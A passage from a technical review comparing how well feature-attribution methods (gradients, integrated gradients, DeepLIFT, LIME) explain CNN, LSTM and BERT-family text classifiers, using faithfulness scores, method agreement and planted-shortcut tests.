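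Cancellation explains why the mean does badly better than Atanasova and colleagues' suggestion that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. Smoothing should also hurt the mean of the plain gradient, but that mean does about as well as the gradient's L2 norm on every architecture.

Three of the nine procedures (the gradient with either reduction, and guided backpropagation with the L2 norm) apparently measure almost the same thing, the size of the gradient. Their agreement across architectures should therefore count as closer to one success for gradient methods than to three.

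### Agreement with human markings

On plausibility, too, the L2 gradient methods do well on all three architectures. The untrained models are a useful comparison, because they show how much of the agreement comes from the network's structure alone. For the L2 gradient, average precision was:

| Model | e-SNLI: trained | e-SNLI: untrained | Reviews: trained | Reviews: untrained | Tweets: trained | Tweets: untrained |
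|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.600 | 0.339 | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.815 | 0.596 |
| LSTM | 0.502 | 0.410 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.710 | 0.546 |
| BERT | 0.615 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.078 | 0.726 | 0.498 |

Random word scores reach 0.297 on e-SNLI, 0.079 on the film reviews and 0.573 on the tweets. The chance level is high for the tweets because people marked about half of the words in them.

On e-SNLI, the untrained LSTM scores 0.410, well above chance. One possible reason is that an LSTM's gradients tend to be larger in some parts of the text than in others, and people may have marked more words in those parts. Training adds 0.36 to BERT's score but only 0.09 to the LSTM's, so the two models differ much more in their gains than in their trained scores. On the film reviews, training adds almost nothing to the LSTM's score, which is consistent with its poor F1.

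BERT agrees best with the human markings on e-SNLI and the film reviews, but not on the tweets, where the CNN reaches 0.815 and BERT's best score is 0.774, with gradient times input. Atanasova and colleagues report that BERT always agrees best, and suggest that agreement rises with a model's performance. The tweets are an exception to both claims, since BERT classifies them better than the CNN does. Another exception to the second claim is on e-SNLI, where the LSTM has a higher F1 than the CNN but lower agreement.

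### Are small, simple networks easier to explain?

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that explanation methods work better on small, simple networks such as the CNN than on large, complex ones such as BERT. In support, they state that the CNN has the best faithfulness for seven of nine methods. The published averages give less support. In those averages, the CNN is best for six of the nine methods on e-SNLI, four on the tweets and none on the film reviews, where the LSTM is best for all nine.

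The averages over all five properties are also mixed. The top procedure scores highest on the CNN for e-SNLI and the film reviews. On the tweets, the order reverses, with 0.754 for BERT, 0.720 for the LSTM and 0.681 for the CNN.

The CNN for e-SNLI is larger than the four-layer LSTM, leaving out the word vectors and final layers of both. Its filters have four widths that add up to 22 words, with 300 filters per width and 300 numbers per word vector, which gives 22 × 300 × 300, or about 2 million weights. The LSTM has about 0.9 million. The L2 gradient still did better on the CNN, at 34.2 against 38.3. If simplicity is the reason, the CNN's single layer probably matters, not its size.

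The film reviews appear to give the clearest difference between architectures. With the L2 gradient, the LSTM scores 36.2, while the CNN and BERT score 49.0 and 49.1. But the LSTM also starts with a much lower F1, so its curve has less area under it whatever the attribution. Two simple corrections, which are not in the paper but need only its published averages, give different winners:

| Model | Masking score | F1 × 100 | Score divided by F1 × 100 | Score rescaled from 33.3 to F1 × 100 |
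|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.2 ± 2.0 | 56.7 ± 1.9 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| CNN | 49.0 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| BERT | 49.1 ± 9.2 | 85.6 ± 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The first correction divides the masking score by the model's full F1, and BERT comes out best. The second also takes account of the lowest level that F1 is likely to reach. It subtracts 33.3, the level of a constant answer, from both the masking score and the full F1 before dividing. On that scale the LSTM is best by a wide margin. (Rescaling in general raises further questions, which come up later.)

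Variation between seeds makes both rankings uncertain. BERT's lead under the first correction is 0.06 to 0.07, but one standard deviation of its masking score corresponds to 0.11. Under the second correction, one standard deviation is 0.09 for the LSTM, 0.13 for the CNN and 0.18 for BERT. The LSTM's lead over BERT is only as large as BERT's standard deviation, and the CNN and BERT are too close to rank.

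The second correction seems better because a model with every word hidden will normally give the same answer to almost every text, which leaves its F1 above zero. It also gives all three models the same best possible rescaled score, 0.05, which a model would get if hiding the first 10% of words brought F1 down to the lower limit. The LSTM's 0.12 is close to that.

This could partly be fragility, since a model that is barely better than guessing may lose its remaining skill after any disturbance. But occlusion's score of 45.0 on the same LSTM becomes 0.50 after rescaling, so the order of the words clearly matters. The result also depends heavily on the lower limit. The untrained LSTMs had an average F1 of 0.363, not 0.333, and using 0.363 as the limit lowers the trained LSTM's rescaled score to about zero, which is better than a perfect attribution should achieve. Because the ranking changes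 this much with a reasonable choice of scale, it cannot support a claim about which architecture is easiest to explain.

### What else differs between the models

Even a perfect scale would leave the cause of a difference unclear, because several other things change along with the architecture. On the film reviews they include:

| | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained parts | Word vectors | Word vectors | Whole network |
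| Input vectors | GloVe, 300 numbers | GloVe, 100 numbers | Word pieces, 768 numbers |
| Main layers | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Approximate size | 135,000 weights | 160,000 weights | 110 million parameters |
| Maximum training | 100 passes | 100 passes | 5 passes |
| F1 | 0.773 | 0.567 | 0.856 |

The sizes of the CNN and LSTM again leave out the word vectors and final layers. The two networks are close in size, so size cannot explain the large gap between their masking scores on the reviews. Both are hundreds of times smaller than BERT, so comparing either with BERT cannot separate the effects of size, depth and pretraining.

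The paper does not explain how it matched BERT's word pieces with the words that people marked. Masking may also disturb the CNN and LSTM differently from BERT, since only BERT was pretrained with a mask token.

Text length is a further complication for the film reviews, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the average review has 835. BERT therefore cannot have processed most reviews in full. The paper does not say whether the CNN and LSTM received the same shortened texts. If they did not, BERT never received some of the words that people marked and some that the other models used.

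Extra models could separate some of these factors. A transformer trained from random weights would show the effect of pretraining. An LSTM on top of BERT's vectors would have input similar to BERT's, and stopping BERT's training early could bring its F1 closer to the CNN's. None of these would be a perfect match, but they would quickly show if the method rankings followed pretraining or accuracy instead of the type of network.

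### Later comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the full design with a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on text. The closest is *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026), which doesn't include BERT. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski trained an LSTM and a CNN to separate Reuters articles from fake news, and scored three explanation methods by AOPC (higher is better) and by how many top words they had to remove to change the label (lower is better).

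| Method | LSTM: AOPC | LSTM: words removed | CNN: AOPC | CNN: words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.441 | 9.9 | 0.650 | 4.8 |
| LIME | 0.440 | 9.7 | 0.616 | 5.0 |
| SHAP | 0.473 | 9.5 | 0.528 | 4.9 |

SHAP has the best AOPC on the LSTM and the worst on the CNN. This would be a clear case of a ranking that depends on architecture, but the evidence is thin. Siwek and colleagues report no variation between seeds, and their averages for the number of words removed are consistent with a sample of only 60 articles. The differences on the LSTM are also small. SHAP used only 100 masked versions of each article, compared with about 1,000 for LIME, which may partly explain its poor result on the CNN.

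Their CNN also differs from the usual kind because it averages each filter's activations over the text instead of keeping the maximum, so the gradient reflects slightly weaker phrases as well as the strongest one. Integrated gradients might do less well on a CNN with max-pooling. Siwek and colleagues advise against comparing scores between the two models, because the scores depend on properties of the classifier. But they make such a comparison themselves when they interpret the CNN's lower number of removed words as a sign that its evidence is concentrated in a few phrases.

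*DeepFaith* (2025) introduces a new explanation method and tests it against existing ones on an LSTM and a transformer, using film reviews and news articles. The new method has the best overall faithfulness on both architectures for the reviews and matches the best existing method on the news. The comparison doesn't include a CNN, and it ranks the methods on each model rather than testing which model is easier to explain.

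For images, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 explanation methods on eight networks, including CNNs and several kinds of transformer. It finds that method rankings from CNNs do not reliably carry over to transformers. The text benchmark's results are only partly consistent with this, because LIME's rank changed across architectures but the L2 gradient methods led on every one.

An older paper, *DuTrust* (2021), measured faithfulness by how consistent explanations stayed when the text changed slightly. On this measure, an LSTM scored higher than pretrained transformers on sentiment data with every explanation method tested. This seems to favour the idea that smaller networks are easier to explain. But this kind of consistency is not evidence that explanations reflect what the model does, so the result does not confirm the masking scores.

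*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) covers more models, with a CNN, two kinds of LSTM, BERT and two other transformers on each of five datasets. It studies how much small changes to a text can alter its attribution, not how faithful the attribution is. Its CNNs range from about 28,000 parameters for short film reviews to 16.4 million for Yelp reviews. Training CNNs of such different sizes on one dataset would test the effect of size without changing the architecture.

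## Explanation methods agree with each other more on an LSTM than on DistilBERT

Different explanation methods often rank words similarly for an LSTM, but their rankings for DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, are almost unrelated. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five methods on five datasets and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.35 on the LSTM and 0.09 on DistilBERT. The study arose from a dispute about attention weights in which researchers had used agreement between methods to test faithfulness.

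### The argument over attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. Neither was generally true of their LSTM. Attention correlated only modestly with gradients, and its average tau with occlusion was about 0.3 on both SST and the full film reviews (IMDb).

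Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection that noise lowers tau even if two methods agree about the important words, because most words in a long text matter little and their ranking is mostly noise. They replied that noise should affect every comparison, yet gradients and occlusion agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the argument convincing but disputed the experiment with replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without retraining the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding other weights that give the same prediction does not rule out the original weights as an explanation. On SST, making all the weights equal lowered the LSTM's F1 only from 0.831 to 0.822, so there was little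 for attention to explain.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted that a low correlation with gradients counts against attention, but Neely and colleagues questioned this. It counts against attention only if gradients are a reliable standard. If the established methods also disagree with each other, low agreement is not a problem specific to attention.

### Five methods on two networks

Neely and colleagues' LSTM is bidirectional with an attention layer, like Jain and Wallace's. Two of the datasets, SST and IMDb, contain single texts, and the other three contain pairs of sentences. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. In the Quora dataset, it decides whether two questions are duplicates. They trained each network with three seeds and explained 500 test inputs per dataset for each trained model.

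The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline input, and records how much each unit changes. It then works backwards from the output, using the ratio

change in a unit's output / change in its input

at non-linear units in place of the gradient. On the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from earlier, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but DeepLIFT gives the input a score of 1, because the output rose by 1 from the baseline. Grad-SHAP estimates integrated gradients from random points on the path, and Deep-SHAP averages DeepLIFT over a set of baseline inputs.

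To get explanations from DistilBERT's attention, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each token reaches the [CLS] token at the start of the input.

A revised version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, used 1,000 LIME samples per text instead of 250. Its results on SST include:

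| Pair of methods | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The rank correlation of 0.05 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT is close to what unrelated rankings would give. Its standard deviation across sentences is 0.19, compared with 0.16 for random rankings of 20 tokens.

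The gap between the networks is much larger for single texts than for pairs. These are averages of the 2022 results over the eight pairs of methods that remain after leaving out attention and the two closely related pairs (integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP):

| Dataset | Input | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Single text | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST | Single text | 0.66 | 0.10 |
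| MNLI | Sentence pair | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Quora | Sentence pair | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | Sentence pair | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The overall average is 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. The 2021 averages of 0.35 and 0.09 probably exclude the same pairs, since including them would raise DistilBERT's average to about 0.19.

In the 2021 study, attention agreed poorly with the other methods on both networks, with an average tau of 0.18 on the LSTM and 0.16 on DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, the other methods agreed with each other even less, so they are a poor standard for judging attention there. On the LSTM with single texts, the setting closest to Jain and Wallace's experiment, the other methods agreed with each other at 0.66 but with attention at only 0.13 on SST and 0.22 on IMDb. The reply to Jain and Wallace is therefore much weaker for the kind of network they studied than for transformers,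 where it is strong.

The attention figures may be too low, however. Neely and colleagues do not say whether they ranked words by signed or absolute scores. With signed scores, a word that counts strongly against the label would come last, while attention, which is never negative, might rank it first. Jain and Wallace used absolute gradients and found a higher tau on SST, about 0.4.

### Why methods might agree on the LSTM

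If a model's output is a sum of contributions from each word, unaffected by the other words, all five methods should give nearly identical scores when they use the same baseline input, because there is only one natural way to divide the total. High agreement could therefore mean that the LSTM behaves almost like a sum on film reviews, like the additive model in the earlier max-pooling example.

For film reviews, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network that processes each word separately and weights the words by an LSTM's attention. Its F1 was 0.824 on SST and 0.905 on IMDb, compared with 0.831 and 0.902 for the LSTM. This suggests that the LSTM could ignore most interactions between words and still be about as accurate, though it doesn't prove that the LSTM does ignore them.

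Sentence pairs are different, because whether "asleep" contradicts the other sentence depends on what the other sentence describes. The LSTM for pairs also passes the product of the two sentences' vectors to its final layer. Products make methods disagree even when each one is computed correctly. If the output is a × b + c, with a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Method | a | b | c |
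|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Integrated gradients ranks c first and occlusion ranks it last. DistilBERT's attention layers contain many such products even for a single text, which may be why explanation methods applied to it agree no better on single texts than on pairs.

But *Order in the Court* raises the possibility that the methods agree on the LSTM because they share an error. Four of the five methods pass signals backwards through the network, and they may be more alike in practice than in theory. Neely and colleagues used Captum, whose documentation warns that DeepLIFT cannot reach the tanh and sigmoid functions inside the standard PyTorch LSTM. If they used that LSTM, DeepLIFT used ordinary gradients for those functions. Its agreement of 0.87 with integrated gradients would then mainly show that the gradient changes little between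 the baseline and the input. If gradients undervalued early words, as they did in some LSTMs described earlier, both methods could undervalue those words too.

LIME is a more independent check because it uses only the model's outputs. Its agreement with integrated gradients on the LSTM was 0.50 on SST and 0.65 on IMDb. This is better evidence for these attributions than the near-perfect agreement between related methods.

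### Sampling noise, padding and DeepLIFT's rules

The 250 LIME samples were probably too few for long texts. The IMDb reviews in the 2022 version have up to 240 tokens, so LIME would have had barely more samples than coefficients to estimate. With 1,000 samples, LIME's tau with integrated gradients on the LSTM rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb but fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST. Extra samples should not cause such a drop, so other settings may also have changed. For DistilBERT, tau on IMDb was still only about 0.1 with 1,000 samples, so the number of samples does not explain the gap between the networks.

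Approximation error may also affect the other methods. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP estimate the same quantity if they share a single baseline input, but their agreement on DistilBERT was only 0.50. A few random points along the path give a good estimate only when the gradient hardly changes between them, as seems to be the case for the LSTM. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP should give identical results with a single shared baseline. Their tau of 0.45 on DistilBERT suggests that different baselines or implementation details can lower agreement considerably.

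Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline where a method needed one. Padding lengthens short texts so that a computer can process several together, and networks normally ignore it. A text made entirely of padding that the network doesn't ignore is therefore unfamiliar input. Integrated gradients depends on the network's behaviour along the whole path from that input to the real text, while DeepLIFT compares only the two ends. A rerun with DistilBERT's mask token, which appeared throughout its pretraining, would show how much the unfamiliar baseline matters, but neither version of the study reports one.

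DeepLIFT has further problems on transformers. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) had to rewrite its backward pass for BERT because PyTorch did not support the necessary operations on BERT's more complex components. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) expects DeepLIFT to have the same difficulties with layer normalisation and attention as LRP.

Captum's 2026 source code has special DeepLIFT rules for matrix products, softmax (the function that makes attention weights sum to one) and GELU. These rules work even when the network's code calls the operations directly as functions, whereas Captum's guided backpropagation returns ordinary gradients in that case. If the 2021 version lacked these rules, some of DistilBERT's "DeepLIFT" scores came partly from ordinary gradients.

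Comparing only LIME and integrated gradients avoids this uncertainty. In the 2022 results, their average tau over the five datasets was 0.39 on the LSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT, compared with 0.43 and 0.11 for all eight pairs. DeepLIFT may therefore account for part of the gap, but a clear difference remains without it.

### A second measurement with a smaller gap

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, trained the same two types of network with five seeds each. Besides SST and IMDb, they used SUBJ, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences about films, and TREC, where it decides whether a question asks about a person or a thing. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT they found:

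| Dataset | LSTM: tau | DistilBERT: tau | LSTM: Pearson | DistilBERT: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| SST | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| TREC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| IMDb | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The LSTM again has higher agreement on every dataset, but its tau on SST is 0.35 rather than 0.87, and on TREC agreement is nearly the same for the two networks. Both studies used Captum, but they differed in word vectors, training and text preparation, and perhaps in baselines, which Jukić and colleagues do not specify. The size of the gap therefore depends on much more than the type of network.

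Jukić and colleagues prefer the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. In their example, two methods explain "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" a very high score and the other six words tiny scores, but they rank those six words in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Neely and colleagues give a similar example from DistilBERT, where heat maps of one sentence look roughly alike but tau averages only 0.01.

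The Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness, because it hides disagreement about low-scored words, as in the earlier "John" example. It also doesn't remove the gap in the table. Neely and colleagues report that it gave results similar to those from tau in their experiment.

### Attempts to raise agreement

Jukić and colleagues suspected that explanation methods disagree because each position's internal vector contains too much information from other words. During training, they added a penalty called tying, which keeps each vector close to the embedding of its own word. On SST, this raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.65 to 0.86 on the LSTM and from 0.28 to 0.60 on DistilBERT. The LSTM's F1 stayed at 0.78, and DistilBERT's fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

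A second penalty, which makes the vectors within a text less alike, raised the LSTM's correlation to 0.90 but left DistilBERT's at 0.27. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema et al., 2020) had earlier used a similar idea on LSTMs, which increased the correlation between attention and gradients by about 65% on average.

These results support the idea that mixing between words causes much of the disagreement. But the penalties change the model rather than the explanation methods, so higher agreement on the new model doesn't show which attribution was right for the old one.

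Agreement also depends on how easy the text is to classify. Jukić and colleagues grouped texts by how consistently the model classified them during training. On SST, the average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.24 for easy texts, which the model always got right, and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. They suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the label that small changes hardly affect the output, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure. If so, DistilBERT may show less agreement than the LSTM partly because it is more confident. Comparing the two on texts where they are equally confident would test this.

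Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, changed how agreement is measured rather than the model. They ran six methods on a DistilBERT trained on e-SNLI and compared only the highest-scored tokens. They took each token that scored higher than both its neighbours and above the text's average, rather than the same number of tokens from every text. This helped mainly integrated gradients and gradient times input, whose agreement scores rose by only 0.01 and 0.02 compared with a fixed list of four tokens. Their scores did not rise compared with lists longer than five.

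In this experiment, LIME and a version of SHAP that also works by hiding tokens agreed with each other most. Neely and colleagues used only one such method, LIME, so the low average agreement they found for DistilBERT may partly reflect their choice of methods.

More recent work looks for causes of disagreement in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests whether six methods systematically favour certain tokens or positions. It uses an older and a newer BERT-based classifier, and some of its inputs are artificial sequences of full stops and commas. It does not include an LSTM, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison between an LSTM and a transformer.

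### Whether agreement is evidence of quality

Jukić and colleagues argue that a single trained model can have only one correct ranking of words for a given prediction, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that there is always one ideal ranking, and the a × b + c example supports their doubt. Occlusion and integrated gradients rank the inputs differently in that example because occlusion measures what happens when one input is removed, while integrated gradients divides the total change among the inputs. Both do so correctly.

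Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that some disagreement is unavoidable, citing a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive requirements at once. They treat a disagreement between two methods as informative only if the methods use the same baseline, path and way of removing words, and few of the pairs in these experiments do.

Low agreement on DistilBERT is therefore weak evidence that any particular method fails there. But it does mean that a reader's idea of which words mattered will depend much more on the choice of method than it would for the LSTM. High agreement on the LSTM doesn't show that the attributions are right.

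Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods, having people check whether the explanations match their intuition, and running diagnostic tests like those of Atanasova and colleagues. Checking against intuition measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Neely and colleagues also plan to use artificial data built so that only one ranking can be correct, which is more promising.

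## Planted shortcuts: methods that work on an LSTM and fail on BERT

If researchers know which word a classifier depends on, they can check an attribution against that word instead of against a second method. Bastings and colleagues made this possible for an LSTM and BERT by planting artificial tokens in the training data. Gradient times input ranked a single planted token first in every test sentence on the LSTM, but in only 29% of them on BERT. The L2 norm of the gradient found two-token shortcuts on BERT but missed half of the tokens on the LSTM.

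### How the protocol works

In the simplest version, Bastings and colleagues add two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the model's vocabulary. For each new example, they copy a random film review, insert one of the tokens at a random position and set the label to 0 or 1 to match the token, regardless of the review's sentiment. The copies enlarge the training set by 20%, so about one training text in six contains a shortcut. They train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.

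On a test set in which every text contains a shortcut, models trained on the mixed data averaged 99.95% accuracy for the LSTM and 99.91% for BERT. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, the level of chance, so the planted tokens must make the labels predictable. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The explanation method then ranks the tokens of each test text. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut:

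- **Single token:** #0 or #1 fixes the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 fixes the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and the one that comes first fixes the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, to teach the model that one token is not enough.

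Precision means the same thing for both architectures. A perfect attribution scores 1 on either network, and random rankings on the LSTM scored 0.10 or less. The masking scores in the benchmark of CNN, LSTM and BERT had no common scale because they depended on each model's initial accuracy. Sarpong and Commey point out that human markings alone cannot replace planted tokens, because the markings do not show what the model relies on.

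The accuracy checks are weaker for the two-token shortcuts. A model that used #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would still score 100%, because every text in the shortcut test contains the context token. Training includes ordinary reviews with only one planted token to discourage this, but the published checks do not test whether this worked.

### The reversal between the LSTM and BERT

The LSTM was bidirectional with an attention layer, and BERT was the smaller of its two versions. On SST, the precision of four methods was:

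| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME (3,000 samples) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

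Of the four methods, only LIME works reasonably well on both the LSTM and BERT, though it is clearly weaker on two-token shortcuts than on single-token ones.

Each result comes from a single training run, so some differences could be due to the random seed. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment on IMDb and on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, which gives nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, each with its own trained models. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM than on BERT in eight of them and tied in the other. The L2 gradient did better on BERT in eight and was nearly perfect on both networks in the remaining one. Variation between seeds is very unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

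The L2 gradient's precision of 0.50 on the LSTM suggests that it usually found one of the two planted tokens and missed the other. This is probably not because the LSTM ignored the context token, although the accuracy checks cannot rule that out. Integrated gradients, with the unknown-word token as its baseline, reached a precision of 0.87 on the same LSTM, so it must have ranked both planted tokens at the top in at least 74% of the sentences. It would rarely rank a token that high if the network ignored it.

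The gradient may miss the context token because that token works like a switch. Suppose the output is a × min(1, c), where a = 1 represents the indicator token and c = 2 the context token. Removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. But a small change in c has no effect, because c is well above the point where the switch turns on:

| Method | Indicator token | Context token |
|---|---|---|
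| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ¾ | ¼ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |

This would explain why integrated gradients identified more of the context tokens than the plain gradient did, but not why the plain gradient does not have this problem on BERT, which had to learn the same rule.

### A wrong sign instead of a missed word

Gradient times input scored low on BERT, but it may still have been sensitive to the planted token. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. For single tokens on SST, it was 17. Since the token came first in 29% of the sentences, its average rank in the others must have been about 23. SST sentences have about 20 tokens before BERT splits the rarer words and adds its own markers, so 23 is close to last place. Uninformative scores would put the token near the middle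 of the list.

The ranking runs from the strongest evidence for the predicted label to the strongest evidence against it, so a token near the bottom has a large negative score. It would stand out in a heat map, but in the colour for evidence against the label. Ranking by absolute score might find it much more often, but Bastings and colleagues do not report that version. The L2 norm has no sign, so it cannot place a token at the bottom for this reason.

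Averaging the entries of the gradient gives a similar pattern. On BERT, its precision for single tokens was 0.41 on all three datasets, compared with 0.99 for the L2 norm. On IMDb, the planted token had a mean rank of 132, even though it came first in 41% of the reviews. The token's gradient is evidently large, but its entries can have a positive or negative sum. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for another team's finding that gradient-based methods identified single-token shortcuts in SST only 12% to 13% of the time.

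The reversal is still a problem for anyone who reads signed scores as evidence for or against a label, but it is weaker evidence that gradient times input cannot locate important words in BERT.

### How much the settings matter

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations, whether it used logits or probabilities. Layer normalisation is a likely reason. BERT normalises each token's vector right after the embedding step, and normalisation cancels a change of scale. On the straight line between the text and the zero baseline, the vectors only shrink or grow, so the network's output stays almost constant until very close to zero. The gradients along the line then differ in size but not in direction, and averaging them gives the same ranking as using one. (This is exact only if the method also scales the position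 information that BERT adds to each token.)

Normalisation also makes the positive and negative scores before it nearly cancel, so the signs of BERT's scores may be unreliable. The two methods also match on an image transformer, where *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) measured nearly the same faithfulness for gradient times input (37.0) and integrated gradients (36.6). Random scores reached 26.9 and the best method 62.8.

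Changing the baseline input makes a large difference on BERT. For single tokens, the precision of integrated gradients on logits was:

| Baseline input | SST | IMDb | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

On BERT, integrated gradients works better with the mask token as its baseline than with the zero vector on all three datasets. Padding is the best baseline on SST and the worst on the other two, so testing it on SST alone would have been misleading. On the LSTM, the method found at least 99% of single-token shortcuts with any of the baselines. A paper that reports only "integrated gradients", without naming the baseline, could therefore be describing a method that works on both networks or one that fails badly on BERT.

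With the mask baseline, using probabilities instead of logits lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST and from 0.69 to 0.27 on the toxic comments. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely changed much. If the normalisation explanation is right, extra steps do not help with a zero baseline because nearly all of the output's change occurs too close to zero for them to capture.

LIME's results depend on the number of samples and on the token that replaces removed words. With 100 samples, it found 67% of the single-token shortcuts in toxic comments on BERT, and with 3,000 it found all of them. For the token-in-context shortcut on SST, replacing words with the unknown-word token gave a precision of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handles the unknown-word token better because it appeared during fine-tuning, while the mask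 token did not. The better replacement therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a comparison that uses the mask token throughout would favour integrated gradients over LIME.

### Do residual connections explain the reversal?

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the L2 gradient works better on BERT because residual connections make its gradients less noisy. No later study appears to have tested this by adding or removing the connections and repeating the protocol.

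*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) is consistent with this idea. It found that gradients in a deep network without residual connections look like white noise, so similar inputs have unrelated gradients, while a 50-layer network with residual connections kept some structure. However, that paper is about why deep networks are hard to train, and the LSTM in the shortcut experiment has only one layer. An LSTM's memory also has something like a residual connection, because each step adds new content to what is left of the old.

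Noise also doesn't explain the LSTM results well. It should make single tokens harder to find too, but the L2 gradient found 95% of them on SST and all of them on IMDb. On the toxic comments, the L2 gradient found only 37%, but the planted token had a mean rank of 2. Some other token must have regularly scored slightly higher, which looks more like a systematic bias than noise.

The conjecture also does not explain why gradient times input does worse on BERT. That method uses the same gradients, so cleaner gradients should have helped it too. Ali and colleagues blame attention and layer normalisation for its problems on transformers. Mehri and colleagues identify BERT's GELU function as another source, and they prove that residual connections do not disturb the sum of the scores. Neither study removes residual connections, so the conjecture about the L2 gradient remains open. Training stacks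 of LSTM layers with and without residual connections on the same planted shortcuts could test it.

### A CNN and hybrid documents

Bastings and colleagues did not include a CNN. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made the closest comparison in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They tested a CNN and an LSTM but not BERT, and they mixed sentences from different documents instead of planting tokens.

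The networks were trained on ordinary Yelp reviews and on newsgroup posts about 20 topics. Hybrid documents were then made by shuffling the sentences of the test documents and joining them ten at a time. If the network classifies a hybrid document as being about medicine, the strongest evidence should be in a sentence from a medical post. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it scores highest for the predicted class is in such a sentence.

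Poerner and colleagues did not rely only on evidence marked by people, because people can miss words that a network uses. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network can easily learn the name as a sign of that topic, but a person marking relevant words would not choose it, and the annotator in their example did not.

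The LSTM and the CNN used the same pretrained word vectors and had main layers of the same width. The share of hits was:

| Method | Yelp: LSTM | Yelp: CNN | Newsgroups: LSTM | Newsgroups: CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
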